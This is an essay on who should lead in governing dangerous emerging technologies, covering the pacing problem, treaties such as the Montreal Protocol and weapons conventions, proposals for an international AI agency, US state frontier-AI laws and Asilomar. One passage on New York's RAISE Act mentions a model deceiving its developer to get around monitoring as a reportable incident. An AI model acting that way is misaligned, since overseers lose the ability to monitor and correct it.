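# Who Should Lead in Governing Dangerous New Technologies: Governments, Scientists or Companies

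## What is being governed, and what it means for regulators to lag

Technology governance is the setting and enforcing of rules for how people develop and use a technology. Governments do most of it for familiar products such as cars and pesticides, and they usually start some years after the product goes on sale. This delay is risky for a few new technologies because they could cause very serious harm before laws are in place. People have argued for decades about whether someone else should write the first rules for these technologies or governments should act much faster.

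Three technologies matter most to the argument today. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Synthetic biology is the engineering of living things, often with standard genetic parts that researchers can order and combine. Solar geoengineering is a set of proposals to cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space.

### What makes an emerging technology dangerous

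A dangerous emerging technology is one that is still changing fast and whose misuse or failure could cause large harm across borders. Usually, most of the people who understand it work for its developers, which explains much of the trouble regulators have with it.

The scale of possible harm is easiest to see in synthetic biology, where researchers have already assembled the polio virus and the 1918 flu virus from scratch, as Allenby notes in *Governance and Technology Systems* (2011). The effects of solar geoengineering would cross borders, since a country that released reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would change its neighbors' climate as well as its own. Frontier AI changes so fast that rules written for OpenAI's GPT-3 would need substantial revision for its successor, GPT-4, according to Thomas's *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*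 (2026). As for expertise, private firms built the frontier models with private money and outside any publicly designed framework, unlike earlier computing, according to IGCC's *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*.

Many new technologies fall outside this group. *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of AI* (Johnson and Bowman, 2021) argues that national agencies can handle drones and self-driving cars by slightly adapting existing rules, because these machines stay within clear jurisdictions and the agencies already oversee conventional aircraft and cars.

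Broad names also make technologies harder to regulate. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts AI, synthetic biology and climate engineering among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one label covers many activities with very different risks. A rule that targets the label will restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research defined the prohibited work clumsily, and researchers easily got around the restrictions.

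### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast law and oversight respond. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that the gap was widening because technology was speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others get no meaningful oversight.

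Marchant's example of an obsolete rule comes from the US Clean Air Act. In 1990 Congress set a series of increasingly strict requirements for places with too much ozone, and based them on the limit at the time, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and a great deal of litigation followed. Nanotechnology is an example of missing oversight. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalled colleagues who had insisted 15 years earlier that only "hard law", meaning enforceable statutes and regulations, could govern it. As of 2021, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

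The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence that it is growing. Much of Marchant's evidence for acceleration consists of counts of patents, papers and DNA sequences in the public GenBank database, which held 606 sequences in 1982 and more than 108 million in 2009. A count of sequences is weak evidence about how many new dangers need a rule. Marchant also grants that scholars dispute how far agency rule-making has slowed, and why.

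The Collingridge dilemma, which the British historian of science David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is about knowledge as well as speed. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", because other technologies and whole industries have grown up around it. His example was the car, as Croy recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 designers could have changed almost anything about the car, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded gasoline. The damage is now well known, but very little about the car is still easy to change.

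The Collingridge dilemma seems to be distinct from the pacing problem. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, wrote on the blog Technology Liberation Front that the dilemma is in a sense the pacing problem restated, with more stress on how quickly people adopt new tools. But if Congress could pass a statute in an afternoon, the pacing problem would mostly disappear, while the Collingridge dilemma would remain, because members of Congress in 1908 would still have had no idea that they ought to do something about smog.

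The historical record shows more success at controlling technologies than the dilemma, taken literally, would allow. Parson reviews several decades of that record and finds the dilemma weakest where the mechanism of harm is already familiar. A new engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." Aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyze, but their risks are concentrated in a fairly small number of standardized systems, and engineers could build in layers of backup without knowing every way those systems might fail. Control has been slowest where scientists first had to discover how the harm occurred, as with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer. Control is also hard where the harm depends on how people react. One worry about climate engineering is that the prospect of a cheap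 fix would weaken the political will to cut emissions, and no laboratory test could show in advance whether it would.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo cheaply. Croy fairly objects that this flexibility costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring air pollution. Croy's answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car was arguably a new technology in 1990, yet people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the original car.

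### Why regulators fall behind

Regulators can lag because they lack information, because they disagree, or because their procedures are slow. Each cause calls for a different solution, but people who complain about "slow government" often don't distinguish between them.

The most obvious problem in regulating frontier AI is missing information. To judge a model's risks, a regulator needs details of its training data, training methods and safety tests, which Thomas describes as either trade secrets or know-how in the heads of insiders. Government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret these details. Outside researchers may not be able to fill the gap either. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warned, on a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), that only people with access to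 the necessary chips can do the research that would hold the labs to account. The remedy here is to get regulators the facts and skills they need, through disclosure duties, public testing labs or better salaries.

The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, stalled because governments disagreed, and more facts would not have helped. Most countries wanted rules. But in December 2021, after eight years of discussion, governments had found almost no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks, as Trager (2022) reports in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*. Trager interprets this as a sign that some powerful states will not give up a weapon they expect to be useful. Domestic lawmakers can also have many proposals but little agreement. Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI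 Transition*, counted more than 300 AI bills in the US Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures. Disagreements like these call for bargaining, and for the weapons Trager suggests letting a few states keep them and offering security guarantees to those that abstain.

Slow procedures can hold up officials who know what they want to do. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, which made the ban unworkable. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts ruled that only Congress could change the rule, which it did in 1996. According to *Governing AI Without Agencies*, US agencies now face further obstacles because companies have more room to challenge rules in court and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous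 statute. The remedies in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) include faster rule-making, expiry dates for statutes and compulsory periodic reviews.

Real cases combine these causes. Procedure alone probably doesn't explain the thirty-eight-year delay over food additives, some of which presumably came from disagreement in Congress. But the right remedy depends on which cause dominates. A faster procedure does little for an agency that doesn't understand the product, and it can produce a bad rule sooner. A committee of company engineers can supply missing facts, but it can't settle a dispute between two governments.

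### The kinds of rule

A binding framework is a statute, regulation or treaty that the parties it covers must follow by law. Treaties bind only the states that join them, and they do not cover private companies unless a government passes its own law, as Johnson and Bowman point out. When they wrote, the United States, Canada and Australia were not parties to the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms.

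Soft law consists of guidelines, codes, pledges and standards that set expectations but that courts don't enforce directly. Governments write a lot of it, though people tend to associate it with companies. Marchant wrote for the Carnegie Council that he and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, collected 634 AI soft-law programs and found that governments had set up more of them than any other kind of body. About two-thirds of the programs had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. President Trump's "morally binding" AI accord is a current example of soft law. According to *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), it leaves AI companies free to define the scope of their own oversight.

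Peer-based norms and private standards are both soft law, but they differ in who sets them and how they are enforced. A peer-based norm is a limit that members of a scientific or technical community set for one another and uphold through reputation, funding and publication. In stem cell research, for example, the top journals will not publish scientists who cannot show that they followed the field's agreed standards. A private standard is a technical or management rule written by companies or a non-government standards body. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has published standards on the trustworthiness of AI. Firms can ignore such a standard unless a legislature writes it into law, though foreign buyers and trading partners may insist on it.

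A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. A supervised SRO does this under a government agency that can reject or change the rules. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokerage firms must join and which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists the main features as compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervisor with a veto. The supervising agency is also a public backstop, which can step in if the private rules are missing, weak or ignored.

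| Instrument | Who writes the rule | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding framework | Legislatures and agencies; for treaties, governments jointly | Everyone the statute covers; for treaties, only states that join | Regulators and courts; for treaties, member states or a monitoring body, if there is one | Fines, bans or prosecution; for treaties, often only diplomatic pressure |
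| Soft law in general | Governments, companies, international bodies | Nobody by law; signatories by their word | Often nobody | Bad publicity, or the threat of real regulation |
| Peer-based norm | Scientists and their societies | Researchers who need the field's journals, grants and good opinion | Editors, funders and colleagues | Rejected papers, lost grants, lost standing |
| Private standard | Companies and standards bodies | Firms that adopt it or whose customers demand it | The firm itself, its customers or an outside auditor | Lost sales or certification |
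| Supervised SRO | The industry body, with the agency's approval | Every firm that the law requires to join | The body's own examiners, with the agency above them | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business |

Rules can move between these rows. Once an industry has settled on a set of principles, a court may hold a company liable for harm caused by ignoring them, and an insurer may refuse coverage. In the other direction, the European Union's AI Act is binding law but leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies.

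### Four views on who should lead

One view is that governments should lead through binding law, because only they can compel an unwilling company and voters can replace them. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler describes the choice as between rules made by those who hold AI's power and rules made by institutions that answer to the public.

Others think scientists should lead by setting limits on their own work, since they tend to see hazards first and can withhold the grants and publications their colleagues need. Parson finds that society has unusually strong control over the risks of research itself, partly because public money funds much of it and researchers form small, closely connected networks.

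Supporters of company leadership trust firms and standards bodies to write the first rules because these groups know the products and can revise the rules as products change. In *Governing Emerging Technology*, Thierer (2022) calls flexible soft law and decentralized governance the "second-best option" because he thinks traditional regulation has become unlikely.

In the remaining view, a private body drafts the rules and a government agency has the final say. Thomas favors such a body for frontier AI, arguing that it would combine the industry's expertise with legally binding rules.

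Marchant (2020), in *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem*, expects a mix of flawed tools that partly make up for one another, with no single best arrangement. Even a mix needs someone to go first, and the four views differ on five points: speed (whose rules arrive in time), compliance (whether anyone follows them when doing so costs money), innovation (how much useful progress they hold back), reach (whether they extend to other countries and to firms that refuse to join) and accountability (who can overrule or replace the people writing them).

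## The case for governments leading through binding law

People who want governments to lead start from the fact that private arrangements alone cannot bind a company that hasn't agreed to the rules. Scientific societies and trade associations have that power only when a state delegates it to them.

### Why pledges might not be enough

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues mainly from incentives. In a March 2026 article, he and Bill Baer, a former assistant attorney general for antitrust, attributed the privacy abuses and misinformation of the social media era to business decisions. They argued that the platforms pushed costs and risks onto society and kept the savings, and that many of the same firms are now in a position to dominate AI. "Power does not regulate itself," they concluded. In September, Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than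 industry self-regulation* addressed the need to ensure that the frontier labs' decisions serve the public interest.

The argument also rests on who bears the risk. Someone who has never used an AI model could still die from a pathogen that a stranger designed with one. That person has no contract with the developer, owns none of its shares and can't take their business elsewhere, so their only say is through a government. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* calls this the democratic gap, and accepts that private firms are indispensable for the technical side of oversight. But how much risk a society should accept is a question of values, and when industry regulates itself, companies make that decision for everyone else.

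Competition penalizes companies for being careful. If one company spends six months on safety tests and its rival doesn't, the rival gets to market first. Fauchet (2026) writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." A law that makes both companies run the tests removes most of this penalty.

This may be part of why some companies now ask for regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do. Less flattering explanations are that a large firm can afford compliance more easily than a small one, and that a single national law would be more convenient than a different law in every state. But OpenAI has backed state bills in the meantime, which is some evidence that it wants more than convenience.

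This shows that states have powers nobody else has, but not that they will use those powers in time or write good rules. The best evidence on whether they will comes from older treaties.

### How the Montreal Protocol binds countries and still changes

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the strongest example of a binding framework that kept up with new knowledge. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and break down the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised cooperation and research but set no limits. The same year, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, in Montreal,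 governments agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole.

Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer. The treaty worked because its authors built in a way to tighten it:

1. At least every four years, panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. The technology panel and its committees include many engineers from industry, since they know which substitutes work in a refrigerator or a fire extinguisher.
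2. The member governments use these reviews to decide whether to speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the treaty's list. This is called an adjustment. Governments try to reach consensus, and if they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones.
3. The adjustment binds every member six months after the treaty's depositary sends formal notice. No parliament has to ratify it, and a government that dislikes it can escape only by leaving the treaty.

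In 1990 the members used this procedure to turn the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries up to 1996. But adding a new family of chemicals requires an amendment, which is slower and binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which are harmless to ozone but warm the climate.

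The treaty also made it expensive to stay out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, and further trade limits followed, so a country outside the treaty that sold CFCs or products containing them lost customers each time another country joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid their conversion costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Eventually every member of the United Nations joined, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of the listed ozone-depleting substances.

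Some cheating still happened. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after this became public. The researchers could measure the chemical in the air, so they did not need permission to inspect factories.

### Why DuPont changed its position

The behavior of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, shows how expecting a binding rule affects what a company does. In the mid-1970s DuPont said it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful. It looked for substitutes for a few years, then largely gave up around 1980, when new US regulation began to look unlikely. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so nobody would have bought them while CFCs were legal.

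In 1986, when new regulation again seemed likely, DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs but still resisted a complete phase-out. In early March 1988 its chairman told US senators that the evidence didn't justify one. Later that month a large scientific review found that ozone was declining over much of the Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs.

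Historians disagree about how much DuPont was moved by science and how much by business. It was further along with substitutes than many of its European competitors, so it stood to gain from a rule that made everyone switch. Both explanations support the case for binding law. Even if the science persuaded DuPont, the change took fourteen years and a treaty. Any profit from switching existed only because governments were about to ban the cheaper product.

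The comparison with AI is weaker here. DuPont could replace CFCs with another chemical that cooled refrigerators about as well and could be sold at a higher price. A frontier AI company that gives up a dangerous capability may have nothing similar to sell in its place. It would probably fight limits on capabilities harder and for longer than DuPont fought limits on CFCs.

### Chemical weapons, biological weapons and inspections

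Air samples can't reveal most violations of an arms treaty, so someone has to inspect sites in person. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows such inspections, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no comparable system.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers weapon ingredients that also have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Chemicals with more peaceful uses face lighter rules. For example, a plant must declare its production of a Schedule 3 chemical to its government only if it makes more than 30 tonnes in a year. The government passes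 the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which can send inspectors to check larger plants.

Chemical companies helped design the inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention. During the 1980s and early 1990s, their trade associations advised the negotiators, and some firms let governments practice inspections at working plants. These trials helped solve the problem of protecting trade secrets during inspections. Under what the treaty calls managed access, a company can cover up equipment or papers that have nothing to do with the inspection, as long as it finds another way to show that it complies. The industry helped because it didn't want the public to associate it with poison gas, and because the treaty would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out. The main American trade association lobbied the Senate to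 ratify the treaty in 1997.

The results of the Chemical Weapons Convention are good, with serious exceptions. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But investigators concluded that Syria's air force dropped sarin and chlorine after the country joined in 2013. The treaty allowed investigators to establish what Syria had done, but it did not stop the attacks.

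The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program for years after signing, as Russia admitted in 1992.

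From 1995 to 2001 the members negotiated a protocol to fix the problem. The draft would have made governments declare certain facilities, such as high-security laboratories and some vaccine plants. It also allowed visits to randomly chosen sites and investigations when one country accused another. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it wouldn't catch cheaters and would put biodefense work and companies' secrets at risk. Other governments wouldn't go ahead without the United States, and the talks collapsed that December.

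The American drug industry had opposed routine visits throughout. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, so one stolen sample could give away a product. The industry was more open to investigations based on specific evidence. Its opposition made the protocol harder to defend in Washington, but it probably wasn't decisive. The US government also had its own secret biodefense projects to protect, and countries such as Iran were using the talks to attack Western export controls.

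Biological weapons work is also harder to inspect. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of material, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial, using the same equipment that makes vaccines. Comparing the chemical and biological weapons conventions therefore doesn't isolate the effect of industry cooperation. The two conventions still show that a ban without verification can fail badly, and that verification is much easier to agree on when the companies being inspected stand to gain from it.

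### Proposals for an international AI agency

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sees frontier AI training as more like a chemical plant than a vial of bacteria. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialized chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

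Belfield's plan begins with national law. A company would tell its government before it started a very large training run, and later it might have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval, as rocket companies do before a launch. Large data centers would report how customers use their chips. To check the reports, an auditor could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for a secret training run. Regulators could delay a model's release until independent tests showed that it was acceptably safe.

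An international agency would then check each country's system, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would stop countries without a certified system from importing advanced chips. This resembles Montreal's trade rule but creates a stronger incentive, because countries outside the agreement would lose access to the main input for frontier AI.

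The plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield concedes that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution, already doubts this premise. In his view, the knowledge is public, anyone can buy computing power, and no single country can control which capabilities exist.

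Belfield's argument seems stronger for the training of the largest models, because very few organizations can pay for it. Koonin's is stronger once training is over, because a finished model is a file, and someone who steals or downloads it needs far less hardware to run it than its developer needed to make it. A treaty on chips could therefore delay the first dangerous model but do little to stop people from running copies of it.

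*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes a more modest agency. It would collect evidence, support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, and help poorer countries build up their own regulators. It would not license every model, and a coalition of willing countries could start it without waiting for the United States and China. It could not compel anyone, so on its own it would not give supporters of binding law what they want. But the Vienna Convention on ozone also required little, and the Montreal Protocol grew out of it about two and a half years later.

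Governments are already forming separate groups. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with headquarters in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The United States is not a member.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it the day it opened. Signing expresses an intention to join, and a country is bound only once it ratifies. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. At the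 end of 2025 it still had too few ratifications.

Even in force, the convention would put little direct pressure on a frontier AI company. It requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks in some other suitable way. The convention does not cover national defense. It has no inspectors or fines, and members mainly report to one another. It is formally binding, but each country decides how much its own AI industry has to do.

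### What AI statutes in the United States require

Three states have passed the laws that most directly bind American frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same | Same |
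| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |

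All three laws make large developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company identifies and handles catastrophic risks. The version of the Illinois bill that legislators considered before passage defined such a risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The companies must also report "critical safety incidents". In New York, these include theft of a model's trained parameters that leads to harm and a loss of control that injures someone, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* explains. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls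 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York weakened its law before it took effect. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version cuts both by 90 percent. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. That would matter little to a company that expected to earn billions from an early release. The fines may still have some effect, because a violation would also be public and could help people who sue the company later.

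The audit requirement is the Illinois law's biggest step beyond the other two laws. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they are complying, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the state House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, the Daily Herald reported. Their support is a little like the chemical industry's support for inspections, although nobody yet knows how demanding the auditors will be.

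The auditors will mostly check whether a company follows rules it wrote itself. None of the three laws sets a level of danger above which a company may not release a model, so companies still decide the most important question, which is how much risk is too much. The laws require companies to publish their plans, follow them and report what goes wrong. This gives regulators information they lacked before, but it falls far short of the approvals in Belfield's plan.

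### Does a statute freeze what lawmakers know today?

The main objection to binding law is that it locks in what lawmakers understood when they wrote it. Wheeler accepts much of this, writing that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". He proposes that Congress regulate how powerful companies behave and leave the technical details to an expert agency that can revise them. More generally, supporters of binding law want the goals set in the statute and the details placed in parts of the law that officials can change quickly.

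There is good evidence that binding law can adapt to new knowledge. The smog requirements in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments went out of date in 1997 as knowledge changed, but the chapter on CFCs was built to adapt. In it, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American phase-out whenever the Montreal Protocol's members sped up theirs. When the members moved the deadline from 2000 to 1996, the agency followed without a new act of Congress.

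The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed in the convention's schedules. The schedules only determine what companies must declare and what inspectors check. Using a Novichok nerve agent was therefore already illegal when Russian agents did so in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Members later added that family of chemicals to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020 without needing ratification.

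Wheeler's own example is less encouraging, and shows that an agency with flexible powers can still miss the most important development in its field. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave the FCC broad goals, chiefly more competition, and the agency pursued them through more than 100 rule-makings and other actions. Yet Wheeler acknowledges that large firms won. Mergers reunited much of the old AT&T, which an antitrust suit had broken up, and the act did not address the emerging internet.

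Flexible rules also run into legal trouble. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were not enforceable law in American courts. The ruling did not concern the adjustments, but it shows that judges may resist when a body outside Congress fills in the details. American courts now defer to agencies much less than they did then, so a flexible AI law would have to state very clearly what the agency may change, as the CFC chapter did.

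The state AI laws combine fixed and flexible parts. The statutes set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, about five times the computing power that Belfield gives for GPT-4. That threshold could become a poor guide to danger if developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to such definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York is more flexible on reporting, since a new office in its Department of Financial Services can accept federal rules as an alternative standard, according to Davis Polk. The most adaptable part of all three laws is the safety framework, which a company can rewrite as its models change, so the technical details don't become outdated in statute but are left to the companies.

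An AI agency that set those details itself would have to work quickly. Fauchet expects any standard for AI to need revision within a year or two. The Montreal Protocol's members revised it that quickly between 1990 and 1992, but they were only moving the deadlines for a short list of chemicals. An AI regulator would often have to change its tests, which no treaty or statute has yet had to do every year. A test that reveals a dangerous ability in one model may miss it in the next.

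## The case for scientists setting their own limits

Lawmakers often learn about a new danger from researchers, who can stop a risky experiment immediately. People who want scientists to lead think that scientists can use this head start, along with their power to withhold funding, publication and respect, to restrain dangerous research until laws are in place.

### How a scientific community enforces a norm

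Funding is probably the strongest of these powers because it works before an experiment begins. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, can write a limit into the terms of each grant and withdraw the money if a researcher ignores it. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad an experimental gene treatment without his university's approval. He lost several federal grants and a senior post.

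A funder can also hold a whole university responsible for one laboratory, which gives the university a reason to watch its own staff. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes biosafety rules for all research with biohazards at any institution the agency supports, even when someone else pays for the experiment.

Journals act later, once the experiment is over. Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it first, so an editor who refuses a paper takes away much of the reward. But this deters only scientists who expect a refusal, and an author can still try a less careful journal or post the results online.

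Scientists give or withhold esteem through many small decisions about whom to hire, invite to a conference or nominate for a prize. No committee has to meet, so colleagues can react within hours. But they can only shun work they know about, and some scientists win fame by doing what others thought was off limits.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumors in rodents, and other biologists worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a simpler way to combine DNA, which soon allowed many more laboratories to do similar work.

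In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked NIH to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting. The letter was not binding, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory followed it.

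About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, held that meeting in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast. They agreed to end the pause for most experiments and to match containment to the estimated risk, with four levels from minimal to high. The minimal level required only ordinary good practice, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. High-risk work needed airlocks, showers and air pressure low enough to keep microbes from drifting out. The biologist Sydney Brenner also promoted biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants still wanted to put off a few experiments, including those with DNA from the most dangerous microbes.

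Law played some part even here. Near the end of the meeting, lawyers told the participants that they and their universities could be liable if an accident hurt someone. According to many accounts, this talk made doubters more willing to accept limits.

In June 1976 NIH turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines. These set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, banned some experiments, and required universities to set up committees to review the work. Researchers with NIH grants had to follow the rules to keep their funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although many said they would comply. In 1977 Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none.

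Starting in 1978, NIH repeatedly relaxed the guidelines as experience suggested most of the work was safer than people had feared. It is therefore hard to say how much harm the pause prevented, and it may have prevented none. But the pause showed that scientists could stop an entire line of research within weeks and restart it under rules they could loosen.

### What the participants left out

Asilomar's organizers deliberately limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Almost nobody present spoke for the public, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had made public policy in private. Critics have also argued that by treating the question as one of safety, the scientists made themselves the only people qualified to answer it.

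The usual reply is that a wider agenda would have produced no agreement. The participants had less than four days and barely agreed on containment. Journalists also attended, and their reports helped start a public debate. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months and asked a panel of residents to study them. The panel concluded that the work could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, which suggests that other people could accept the scientists' answer.

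The reply is convincing on safety, but less so on the complaint about weapons. The secret Soviet weapons program was expanding at the time, and its scientists later used genetic engineering. Molecular biologists probably couldn't have stopped them, because the program had its own money and didn't need to publish. The ethical questions had only been postponed, and the question of altering human genes came back in 2015.

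### Heritable genome editing and He Jiankui

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and later generations can inherit the change. In spring 2015 Chinese researchers reported that they had used CRISPR, a cheap and precise gene-editing tool, on human embryos that could not develop into babies. That October a UNESCO bioethics panel opposed any heritable edits (UN News, 2015).

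In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its chairman was David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organize Asilomar. In their closing statement, the organizers said basic research could continue, but called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate.

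The organizers didn't explain how to measure a consensus or who would declare that one existed. They also named no funder or agency to enforce the statement. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be acceptable one day under strict conditions, and some readers took this as partial approval.

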